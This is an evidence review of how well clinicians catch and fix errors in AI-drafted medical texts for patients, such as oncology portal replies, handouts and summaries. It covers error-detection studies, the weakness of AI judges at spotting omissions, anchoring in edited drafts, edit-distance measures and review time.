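Reviewing a handout is different because the reviewer must rely more on medical knowledge than on a source document. The closest test is *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a collection of clinical notes. Each note is either correct or contains one planted error, which could be a wrong diagnosis, treatment, drug, next step or cause of infection. Some notes came from medical exam questions and others from real records at three Seattle hospital systems, including a cancer center.

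Two physicians judged whether 569 of these notes contained an error. One was right 80% of the time and the other 72%. They scored 81% and 69% on the exam-based notes, and 76% and 77% on the hospital notes. These accuracy figures also count correct notes that the physicians recognized as correct. Since about half of the notes in the test set contained errors, guessing would be right around 50% of the time.

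The physicians caught 83% and 72% of the notes with a wrong diagnosis, 80% and 82% of those with a wrong drug, and 83% and 69% of those with a wrong next step in care. Telling a chemotherapy patient to mention a fever at the next visit would be a wrong next step.

A reviewer may sense that a text contains an error but correct the wrong sentence, so the error still reaches the patient. On the hospital notes, the first physician's accuracy dropped from 76% to 42% when the test also required pointing to the faulty sentence. The second physician's dropped only from 77% to 71%.

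### How review fixed dictated notes

Review has worked much better in at least one setting. In *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and other health care, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. They do not say who reviewed the notes.

In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) audited 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016 at hospitals in Massachusetts and Colorado. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional medical transcriptionist corrected the text, and the dictating physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made their own careful transcription of each recording and compared all three versions with it.

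| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition output | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. The physicians then cut the remainder by about half, from 41 to 21. The physicians' contribution is much closer to the CARE result than it appears from the headline figures, although the errors left for them were harder to find.

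The transcriptionists had several advantages over a clinician checking an AI-written message. Correcting the text was their job, and they could compare it with the recording. They also knew they would find errors, since the raw text had about 38 per note. Many were absurd, such as "layman will try therapy" for "lamotrigine therapy" (lamotrigine is an epilepsy drug). Others were easier to miss, as when the software replaced the name of one drug, Rapamune, with that of another, verapamil.

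Of 217 signed notes that physicians had dictated themselves, 16 still contained the rows of question marks that transcriptionists leave where they cannot understand a word. In three of these notes, the missing word was clinically significant. The physicians knew what the text was supposed to say, and noticing the question marks takes no medical knowledge. Zhou and colleagues take the remaining marks as evidence that some clinicians may not review their notes thoroughly, if at all.

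The audit may also have missed some errors. When two annotators checked the same 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, though most of the errors found by only one annotator were minor changes of wording. The study is good evidence that review can remove most errors when a trained person has the source and the time to use it. A hospital that gives the whole task to a busy physician is repeating only the last step of the study's review process.

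### Software that flags possible errors

Several groups are trying to help reviewers catch more errors by using software to show them where to look. In CARE, the system in the study by Bedi and colleagues, an AI model rates how well the source supports each sentence of a summary, and sentences with weak support get a red flag. The model also rates how important each sentence of the source is and whether the summary covers it. Source sentences that seem both important and missing from the summary get a blue flag.

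The developers set the cut-offs using documents with a known list of errors. For omissions, they choose cut-offs that should leave no more than 15% unflagged on average, with 95% confidence. This guarantee applies only to documents similar to those used to set the cut-offs, and it depends on the AI-made list of what counts as an omission. To meet it for hospital records, CARE had to flag 62% of the source sentences, so the clinician still has to read most of the record.

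In the clinicians' test, the flags appeared in 37 of the 75 reviews. In those reviews, either the clinician or the software marked 79.0% of omissions, compared with 50.4% in the reviews without flags. Average review time was almost the same.

The 79.0% includes every omission that the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored it. The rate was 60.3% when only the omissions that clinicians themselves highlighted were counted, and the increase from 50.4% could be chance (p = 0.08). Clinicians highlighted only about half of the flagged sentences. Leaving out the rest may have been sensible, because fewer than one flag in five pointed to an omission on the list.

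The study shows that flags can point reviewers to more omissions, but there is little sign that they made the final summaries more complete for patients, which matters more. Clinicians did not score the edited texts. In a GPT-5 check of 70 of them, editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without the flags. The three clinicians were also coauthors of the study, and the software was an earlier version of CARE.

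#### Why AI judges overlook omissions

Software that looks for errors often relies on an AI judge, a second language model that compares a text with its source. Hartford HealthCare's chatbot audit partly relies on one. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on notes of medical consultations. They built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs, the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered fact. A judge passed each pair if it scored the flawed note lower than the clean one, so guessing would succeed half the time.

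Eight versions of the judge had success rates of 79% to 94% for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% for omissions. Real use is harder because a hospital has no clean copy of the note to compare it with. Without one, none of the eight versions flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes.

The likely reason is that an omission leaves no text to check. If a note says that the patient takes a blood thinner, the judge can search the transcript for it. To find an omission, the judge would first have to work out everything that belongs in the note. Rewording the question or having several judges vote changed how many notes the judges flagged, but did not make the judges useful for finding omissions.

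It helped to have the model first list the facts established in the consultation, then check whether the note contains each one. For the woman with a fever after chemotherapy, "Is anything missing from this reply?" would become "Does the reply give a number to call at night?"

Fox and colleagues tested two automated ways of detecting omissions in notes. A program that checked each fact separately detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told the model to follow the same steps detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. It still missed about 63% of the notes with an omission. Both methods failed when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section lacked a finding that the conclusion relied on.

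Patient materials add a difficulty because the source may lack information the text should include. For example, a patient who writes about her fever won't include the clinic's night phone number. Someone has to give the software a list of what a reply about fever after chemotherapy must contain, much as clinicians supplied the list of side effects in the breast radiation study.

*OmitEHR* describes software trained on thousands of hospital summaries to recognize the kinds of facts clinicians tend to include. The software picks the 100 sentences in a new patient's record that it rates most important and checks whether the AI-written summary covers them. Two clinicians reviewed its ten strongest suggested omissions for each of 25 hospital stays. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary, compared with 3.3 for a version that used a language model to judge importance. A hospital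 could train similar software for patient materials, but it would need enough good handouts and messages written by its staff, because summaries that physicians write for each other would be a poor guide to what patients need to know.

#### False alarms

A tool that looks accurate in a test can produce a larger share of false alarms in practice, because real errors are rarer. In Shen and colleagues' planted-error test, where half of the reports were flawed, 91.5% of the errors flagged by the AI model DeepSeek-R1 were real. When they ran the same model on 800 ordinary reports, it flagged 207, and 117 of those (56.5%) contained a real error. In a set with even fewer errors, most of the flags would be wrong, and a reviewer who keeps dismissing false flags may start to dismiss correct ones too.

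Checking the flags before a person sees them can reduce this problem. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025) describes a system that extracts the relevant parts of a report, looks for errors, and then rechecks the errors it flags to discard false alarms. According to the paper, when tested on 1,000 reports, the system cut the number needing human review from 192 with a single prompt to 88, with no loss in error detection.

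### When two checks miss the same errors

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose a clinician and an AI judge each miss half of the omissions. If their misses are unrelated, a quarter of the omissions get past both. If they miss exactly the same ones, half get through, the same as with one check.

There are good reasons to expect some overlap. Amoei and colleagues cite a classic software experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together much more often than expected by chance, probably because some inputs were hard for all of them. In mammography, cancers that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are often hard for AI as well. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up habits of thought that mislead physicians.

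Amoei and colleagues propose that, before using a tool, hospitals have the clinician and the model work on the same cases separately, then count how often each is wrong and how often both are. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice that rate, so the second check catches fewer errors than one would expect from the separate error rates.

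The CARE study allows a rough version of this calculation for omissions. In the reviews with flags, the clinicians highlighted 60.3% of the omissions and the software flagged 56.7%. If the two had worked independently, they would have marked about 83% between them. They marked 79.0%, which suggests that their findings overlapped only modestly more than they would have by chance. The calculation is approximate because it uses averages across documents and because the clinicians could see the flags, which may have influenced what they highlighted.

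That influence is a problem in itself because the second check is no longer independent of the first. Automation bias makes the clinician repeat the model's errors, and a model can also copy the clinician. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model repeated all of the clinician's suggested diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the model's. For a portal message, a nurse could list the two or three things the reply must contain before opening the draft, then check the draft against that list. A similar list helped the AI judges, but none of these studies tested this approach with human reviewers.

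### What this means for texts written for cancer patients

None of these studies measured how many errors clinicians catch in AI-written materials for cancer patients. Their relevance to an oncology clinic depends on the type of text.

The CARE test most closely resembles reviewing a lay version of a tumor board record or a long hospital summary, where the reviewer has to compare the text with a detailed source. It gives good reason to worry about omissions in such texts. The radiology studies are a better guide for simplified scan reports. They suggest that a specialist who also reads the original report would catch perhaps two thirds to four fifths of the factual errors. But the readers in those studies were looking for errors in the report itself, not for places where plain language had changed its meaning.

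The MEDEC results are the most relevant to a standard handout because the reviewer relies mainly on medical knowledge. Several people can also review a handout without rushing, and one may notice an error that another misses.

Portal replies are the hardest case to judge. They are short, which should make errors easier to find, and the reviewer, unlike the clinicians in these tests, may know the patient. A treating oncologist might immediately notice that a draft mentions a drug the patient stopped last month. But the clinicians in these tests knew their task was to find mistakes, and they spent more than 11 minutes on each document in the CARE study and about two to three minutes on each report in Shen and colleagues' study. Someone answering dozens of messages between appointments may not open the chart at all. The number of errors they catch per hour also depends on how many the drafts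 contain.

The studies also tested only some of the errors that matter in these texts. The tested errors included wrong facts, omissions and, in MEDEC, wrong next steps. None of the studies measured how often reviewers notice that a draft doesn't address a patient's fear, or that it overstates the pathology report with a phrase like "the cancer has not spread".

A clinic could measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, but an audit of ordinary drafts would need to be large. If 0.9% of drafts contained a serious error, auditing 1,000 would find about nine such drafts, too few to distinguish a 50% catch rate from an 80% one with any confidence. Planting errors in test drafts would give a clearer answer with far fewer texts, provided the clinic could reliably keep those drafts from patients.

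## What clinicians' edits do to the text

A reviewer who notices an error still has to fix it, and may also change other parts of the draft. These choices determine what the patient reads. The first direct test in oncology compared replies doctors wrote themselves with replies they produced by editing a draft.

### Handwritten and edited replies in oncology

Chen, Guevara and colleagues ran the test in 2023 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston (*The effect of using a large language model*, 2024). An oncologist on the team wrote sample cases, GPT-4 produced 100 more like them, and the oncologist revised these to make them realistic. Each case included a message from an invented cancer patient and background from the patient's medical record, such as the diagnosis, treatments, medications and a summary of the last visit. GPT-4 then wrote a reply to each message.

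Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 messages by hand. In a second stage, each received 26 messages that were new to them, with drafts by GPT-4, and edited the drafts until they were fit to send. The researchers did not tell them who had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases they believed a person had. Each stage produced 156 replies because 56 of the 100 cases went to two oncologists each.

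The oncologists judged 58% of the drafts acceptable without edits. But in 11 of the 156 ratings (7.1%) they saw a risk of severe harm if the patient received the draft unedited, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. The danger was usually that a patient would seek care too late, as in the urgency errors described earlier.

Clinicians' edits barely shortened the AI drafts, which averaged 169 words before editing and 160 after. Replies clinicians wrote themselves averaged 34 words. Editing also barely changed the reading level. On the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the drafts scored 45, the edited replies 46 and the clinicians' own replies 67. A score in the 40s usually means college-level text.

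The researchers also sorted the content of each reply into ten categories. The edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts in these categories, but both differed from the replies doctors wrote without a draft. Doctors writing without a draft more often told the patient to come in, or said what they would do next, such as ordering a test. The drafts and edited replies more often included long explanations of the condition, suggestions for self-care and instructions for what to do if things got worse.

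The evidence is weaker for the most important instruction, to seek urgent care. The preprint of the same study, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023), reports two versions of the comparison, with a different doctor's reply to each of the 56 shared cases each time. The edited replies recommended urgent care significantly less often in only one of them.

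### Anchoring, or better replies?

Anchoring would explain these results well. A doctor writing a reply from scratch has to decide what the patient should do, while one editing a mostly sensible 169-word draft is more likely to check it for errors and can easily overlook a missing "please come in today." The oncologists did shift the drafts somewhat toward action, tending to remove phrases such as "it is important" and add ones such as "to come in," but the overall mix of content stayed close to GPT-4's.

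Milder cases are an unlikely explanation, because both stages used the same 100 cases. The oncologists described the situation as medically severe more often in the second stage (34% of ratings, compared with 22% in the first). However, they all wrote by hand first and edited second, so fatigue or growing familiarity with the task could have contributed.

Chen and colleagues worry that doctors may have adopted the model's assessment of the patient instead of using the draft to express their own. But they also see a possible benefit, because a busy oncologist rarely has time to write 160 words about a side effect and how to manage it at home. If that information is correct, the patient is better off with it, and the oncologists considered most of the drafts safe.

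Doctors also agreed with each other more when they edited drafts than when they wrote replies themselves. The study measured this with Cohen's kappa, which shows how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. Average kappa across the content categories was 0.10 for replies the doctors wrote themselves and 0.52 for edited ones. For example, if two doctors each told a random half of their patients to come in, they would give the same advice in 50% of cases. A kappa of 0.10 would mean that they agreed in 55% of cases, and a kappa of 0.52 that they agreed in 76%.

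More agreement can be good for patients, because the advice they get should not depend on who answers their message. But both doctors here started from the same draft, so they would agree on everything they both left unchanged, including any mistakes. Two doctors who approved every draft without reading it would agree perfectly.

The oncologists made more changes to drafts they considered unacceptable or potentially harmful, which suggests that they were trying to fix the problems they saw. However, nobody rated the harm left in the edited replies, so the study can't show whether editing made the dangerous drafts safe. It also can't show whether the short handwritten replies carried risks of their own. The same doctors edited the drafts and rated their harm, so a danger that a doctor missed would appear in neither the rating nor the edits.

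Danielle Bitterman, the oncologist who prepared the cases, said in a statement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital's parent organization, that keeping a human in the loop is essential but "isn't a single solution."

Replies to real patients show a similar difference in length. At the Dutch hospital in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians saw each draft, then chose whether to start from it or from a blank reply. Replies that kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording had a median length of 54 words, compared with 34 for those started from blank. When clinicians started from the draft but discarded nearly all of it, the median was 37.

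Since the clinicians chose when to use a draft, they may have used drafts for questions that needed longer answers anyway. The hospital's oncology department started from the draft in only 15 of 70 replies, which limits how much the drafts could have anchored the replies.

### Whether edited answers are safer

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), a study of eye doctors in India, includes a safety rating of the finished answers, which is part of what the Boston study lacked. Nine ophthalmologists answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question received one answer written from scratch, one made by directly editing GPT-4o's draft, and one made by telling the model what to change. The doctors then rated one another's answers without knowing which method had produced them.

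Harmful ratings were rare, with 14 for the handwritten answers, 7 for the directly edited ones and 5 for those revised by instruction. In the direct-editing condition, the doctors edited only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%) and left the other 110 exactly as GPT-4o wrote them. Much of the improvement over the handwritten answers therefore probably came from the drafts. Nobody rated the drafts before editing, so the benefit of the edits is unknown.

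In interviews, the doctors described something close to anchoring. One surgeon, who normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, noticed that a draft said one week but left it because it was "not completely wrong." A cancer nurse might likewise leave in a fever threshold slightly different from the clinic's own, and the patient would then have two thresholds to choose between.

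Some edits fixed clear errors. A doctor corrected a draft that said cataract surgery did not involve putting a needle in the eye. Another draft told patients to fast for six hours, which is appropriate before general anesthesia, but this surgery usually needs only a two-hour fast.

Doctors' most common edit was deletion. They almost always removed closing lines such as "consult your doctor," which add little when the doctor is the one answering. In a message about chemotherapy, though, a similar line may contain the only instruction on when to call, so a reviewer who cuts it needs to make sure the instruction appears elsewhere.

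Editing can also introduce errors. When doctors told the model what to change, it carried out the instruction incorrectly at least five times. In one case, a doctor asked it to remove the third sentence and it removed the second. The software highlighted each change, which helped the doctors notice these mistakes.

### When edits do not improve the draft

A Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025), measured quality before and after a physician's edits. It adapted AMIE, the history-taking system that Brodeur and colleagues later tested at a Boston clinic. The new version, g-AMIE, must not give a patient individual medical advice until a physician has authorized that advice.

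g-AMIE interviews the patient by text chat. A second AI program checks each reply before it goes out and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. When g-AMIE has enough information, it writes a clinical note with the patient's account, any measurable findings, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps. A primary care physician then sees the chat, note and message on one screen and can edit the note and message. The physician either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

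The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 invented cases. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed actors in the same cases under the same restrictions. The 20 reviewing physicians had more experience, did not know who had conducted the interview, and were told to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Other physicians then rated the work, including the notes before and after editing.

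The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. But their edits improved the quality of the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases (6.7%), lowered it in 13 (21.7%) and left it about the same in 43. Edits improved the diagnoses more often in the comparison groups, in 20% of the physicians' cases and about 17% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'.

One likely reason is that g-AMIE's diagnoses left less room for improvement. An AI judge scored its leading diagnosis as correct in 81.7% of cases, versus 53.3% and 63.3% for the two comparison groups. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest regression toward the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to fall when measured again. They found no statistically significant improvement from editing across the quality ratings.

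Reviewers consistently corrected details that the AI system, g-AMIE, had made up, and their changes generally improved the follow-up recommendations. Other changes tended to make the choice of tests worse. Reviewers also often shortened g-AMIE's long notes or added advice to seek a higher level of care. A rating of diagnostic quality would miss much of the benefit of some edits, such as an added warning about when to go to the emergency room.

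Despite the high acceptance rate, the independent physicians thought the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. These messages were not necessarily dangerous, because physicians often disagree about the best plan. The cases were also not set in a real hospital, so the reviewer and the rater may have assumed that different tests were available. The reviewers had no special training in the task and could not contact the patient directly.

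The study is only a rough guide to cancer care. It used actors, text chat and primary care cases, and g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google's newer models have long since surpassed. Still, the result is a good reason to measure whether edits help, especially since better drafts contain fewer errors to fix and more correct statements that an edit could spoil.

### Corrections of fact and changes of style

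The most detailed evidence on what clinicians change comes from visit notes drafted by AI scribes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Software located the changed words, and eight researchers classified 713 edits. An edit could belong to several categories, so the shares in this selection of results do not add up to 100%.

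| What the edit changed | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | Deleting "EEG not done" |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" becomes "cramping at night" |
| Medications | 27.3% | "One pump" of an epilepsy drug becomes "500 mg" |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% | "Epilepsy" becomes "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Everyday or technical wording | 7.2% | "Pain" becomes "myalgia" |
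| Degree of certainty | 4.1% | "Due to" becomes "likely due to" |
| Empathy and politeness | 3.1% | Adding that it was a pleasure to see the patient |

Clinicians changed clinical content far more often than wording or tone, but many of the content edits added detail to a statement that was already true, as with the cramping. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, and they could not tell why a clinician had made a change. They also had no category for shortening or reorganizing a note, although clinicians often did both, so the table probably understates how much of the editing was stylistic.

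Clinicians writing notes for colleagues also tend to make changes that would be unhelpful in a patient handout, such as replacing patients' everyday words with medical terms. Their changes to how certain a statement sounds are more relevant, since a small qualification can matter a great deal to someone with cancer. For example, one clinician changed "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious" disease.

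Even when a clinician changes a clinical fact, the model may not have made a mistake. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 visits documented with a commercial AI scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one clinical change that the information given to the model did not support. The clinician may have relied on a recent lab result, for instance, or a conversation with a colleague. Several of the researchers work for Abridge, which makes AI documentation software.

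Jeong and colleagues ask whether each edit changes clinical content, whether the model's source material supports it, and whether most clinicians would want it or only the one who made it. The answers matter if a hospital or vendor wants to train the model on the edits. In an experiment with simulated edits to hospital summaries, training on all the edits made the models write more unsupported statements. Removing the unsupported edits and those that reflected personal taste largely prevented this while keeping much of the improvement from training.

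Messages to patients probably contain many edits of the same kind. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study in which physicians' edits to AI-drafted messages frequently involved scheduling. A nurse who adds "Dr. Lee can see you at three" to a reply about a fever makes it much more useful, even if nothing in the draft was false.

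A clinician may make several kinds of edit to a single reply. In an example from the Dutch hospital, a patient with a stomach virus asked about a stool test. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician changed this to four weeks after the virus, explained what would happen if the result was high, and added sympathy and a get-well wish. A count of changed words would not distinguish the new medical advice from the good wishes.

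### What edit distance can show

Edit distance is usually measured as Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the draft into the version sent. A computer can calculate it for every message, which makes it an attractive way to monitor review.

The number of characters changed is a poor measure of an edit's importance. Changing "You do not need to come in today" to "You need to come in today" deletes only seven characters but reverses the advice. Deleting "Thank you for reaching out to us with your question." removes 52 characters and does not change the medical content.

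Edit distance can still be informative across many drafts. In the Boston study, it was higher for drafts that the oncologists considered harmful or unacceptable. It was also higher when they thought AI had written the draft, though poor writing might have both raised that suspicion and required more edits. Chen and colleagues proposed using edit distance to monitor draft quality and changes in how clinicians work with the drafts. However, edit distance falls both when drafts improve and when clinicians read them less carefully.

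*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians within one health system varied widely in how much they edited AI-written notes. In a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, the AI scribe's vendor measured the share of words that physicians changed in 960 notes. The median was 9%, and 14.9% of the notes had no edits. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

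More heavily edited drafts were not reliably worse. Physicians who rated a separate sample of 356 drafts found an error with potentially serious consequences in 5.3%. The ear, nose and throat specialists reported no problems in any of the 26 drafts they rated. Yet clinicians changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes from that specialty with editing data, compared with 8.3% in family practice. The ear, nose and throat samples were small and came from at most three specialists, but they show why hospitals should not use the amount of editing to rank clinicians by carefulness or departments by draft quality.

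Other measures have similar problems. The Dutch researchers calculated how many of the draft's words appeared in the message sent. Even replies that clinicians wrote from scratch had a median overlap of 16%, presumably because any two replies to the same message share some words. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto et al., 2026) proposes measuring differences in content and theme instead. That would help distinguish a new instruction from a new greeting, but it would not show whether the draft or the edited message was right.

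Edit distance is most useful for following the same clinicians and the same type of text over time. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes, since a change in either could be an early sign that physicians are reviewing less carefully. To interpret a change, a hospital also needs to check the original drafts separately for errors. If clinicians change half as many words as they did a year ago, but the drafts contain just as many errors, they are probably reading less carefully.

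## What review costs in clinician time

Careful review takes time, and oncologists already have many inbox messages to handle. *National trends in oncology specialists’ EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* (Holmgren, Apathy and colleagues, 2025) analyzed Epic activity logs for 15,653 American oncologists. In April 2022, medical oncologists and hematologists received an average of 203 inbox messages a week, 18.3 of them from patients, and spent an average of 72.5 minutes a week on their inboxes. Radiation oncologists received only 4.8 messages a week from patients.

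These figures probably understate the work. Epic's timer stops after five seconds without a click, keystroke or mouse movement, so it misses some of the time a physician spends reading or thinking. The count also leaves out messages that a colleague answered from a shared inbox. Message volume has also grown since then. Patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020, according to a study described in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026).

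### Where the minutes go

To review a reply, a clinician opens the message and perhaps the patient's record, reads the draft, checks what it says, edits it and approves it. Hospital software usually records only the time from opening the message to starting a reply and the time from starting the reply to sending it. The Dutch hospital in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* measured both. In this table, a long draft has more than 78 words.

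| How the clinician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing or editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from blank | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Started from the draft, kept under a tenth of it | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| Started from the draft, kept more | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Kept more of a long draft | 55 s | 145 s | 198 s |

These are medians, so the first two columns don't add up to the third. Clinicians who kept a useful part of the draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing than those who started from blank, but 19 more seconds before they began, presumably because they were reading the draft. The difference in total time was not statistically significant. The logs also don't record how each clinician used those 53 seconds, such as whether they compared the draft with the chart or skimmed it once.

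A long draft can take longer to check than a short reply takes to write. Suppose a doctor types 40 words a minute and reads 240. The median reply written from scratch at the Dutch hospital had 34 words, which would take 51 seconds to type. GPT-4's drafts in the Boston oncology study averaged 169 words, which would take 42 seconds to read. If six statements in the draft each need a 10-second check, the doctor has spent 102 seconds before making any edits. A reviewer has to check whatever the draft includes, whereas a doctor writing from scratch usually knows the reason for each sentence.

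Clinicians still have to do this checking when a draft needs few changes. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports for 24 cases and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They did not report a significant time saving. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox," because physicians who remain responsible for a report have to check all of it, however good it is.

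In the study of physicians' edits summarized by Xi, messages that required clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so common. Giving the model access to the clinic's calendar might save some of the time spent on scheduling edits, but it would not help doctors with clinical interpretation, such as deciding what a new pain means.

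Review can delay a reply to a patient by much longer than the review itself takes. A two-minute review can add a day if the message sits unopened until the next morning. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, summarizes a retrospective study in which adopting a drafting tool was associated with longer turnaround, but using it was associated with faster replies. After-hours work did not fall. Clinicians may have used the drafts mainly for easier messages, which they would have answered sooner anyway.

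### Uptake and time savings in hospitals

In early pilots, clinicians ignored most AI-drafted replies and saved little or no time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of which used GPT-4 within Epic in live hospital systems. In the pilots that reported average use, clinicians used no more than 20% of the drafts, and reply times did not change significantly. In one pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no editing. Yet clinicians often felt that the tools made them more efficient or eased their workload.

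A year later, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* similarly found that uptake was low, editing was nearly universal, time savings were inconsistent and perceived burden was lower. Four researchers worked on both reviews, which cover overlapping years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The strongest test of time savings is *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024). It randomized 52 volunteer physicians at UC San Diego Health to get AI-drafted replies immediately or three weeks later, also followed 70 colleagues without the tool, and analyzed 10,679 replies. Access to drafts increased the time spent reading before a reply by 21.8% (95% confidence interval, 5.2% to 41.0%). Time spent writing the reply fell by 5.9%, but the interval ran from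 a 16.6% decrease to a 6.2% increase. Replies became 17.9% longer.

These effects are small in absolute terms. In the group that got the tool first, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds, and median writing time fell from 70 seconds to between 60 and 65. The physicians had only three to six weeks to get used to the drafts and might have become faster with practice.

The relief clinicians felt could be valuable even if drafts save no time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. The average time per reply did not change significantly, but the mean task load score fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and exhaustion scores also improved. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch. The Boston oncologists also felt that drafts made them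 more efficient.

The Stanford result is weak evidence that the drafts caused the relief. The study had no control group, and only 73 clinicians completed both surveys. Clinicians used a draft for only about one reply in five on average, so such a large drop in their task load scores is surprising.

A later pilot at NYU Langone Health did find faster replies. According to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without one, but the time spent reviewing drafts often offset the saving. Clinicians started from the draft in 19.4% of cases where they saw one. Even if each draft they used saved the full 24 seconds, the average saving across all those cases would be less than five seconds.

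Whether review saves time also depends on what it replaces. Physicians reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less time than a full consultation would have required. A portal draft, by contrast, often replaces only a couple of minutes of typing. A lay version of a scan report usually replaces nothing, so reviewing it adds work.

### How much editing the drafts need

Drafts could save clinicians more time if they needed less editing. Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth tried to estimate how much editing drafts would need, using 146,000 conversations with 10,105 primary care patients from a rural hospital system's portal. They used 144,000 of the conversations for training and drew their tests from the rest.

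For each test message, the researchers compared a model's draft with a clinician's reply. A second AI model checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. It counted the matches (M), the sentences the clinician would have to add (A) and the unmatched draft sentences the clinician would have to delete (D). It agreed with human annotators 96% of the time on whether a sentence had a match.

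The score is 2M / (2M + A + D), where M is the number of matching sentences, A is the number the clinician must add, and D is the number the clinician must delete. It ranges from 0, when no sentences match, to 1, when the draft needs no changes. Suppose the clinician's reply has five sentences, the draft has ten, and two match. The clinician would have to add three sentences and delete eight, so the score is 4/15, or about 0.27. The researchers interpret this as 27% less editing.

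The best commercial set-up scored 0.26, about the same as this example. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing eight themes that clinicians' replies should cover. For privacy reasons, the researchers tested the commercial models on only 100 partly synthetic messages rather than the 146,000 real conversations.

The drafts contained too many answers and too few questions. The table shows how often some types of content appeared in clinicians' replies and in drafts by three small open models before and after the researchers' most elaborate training.

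| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Question about medications | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Medical plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (Patient Care Online, 2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking medication for acid reflux who wrote about persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changes to her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who only corrected the dietary advice would have missed this more important question.

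The training taught the small models which of two replies was better on each theme. It raised their average score from 0.10 to 0.14 on real messages and from 0.16 to 0.20 on the partly synthetic ones. The researchers report a 33% improvement overall, but clinicians would still have to do most of the editing. The best trained model scored 0.25, so a small model that a hospital can run itself nearly matched the best commercial one. Adding the themes to the prompt helped the commercial models less consistently. Gemini's score rose from 0.23 to 0.26, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell from 0.25 to 0.22.

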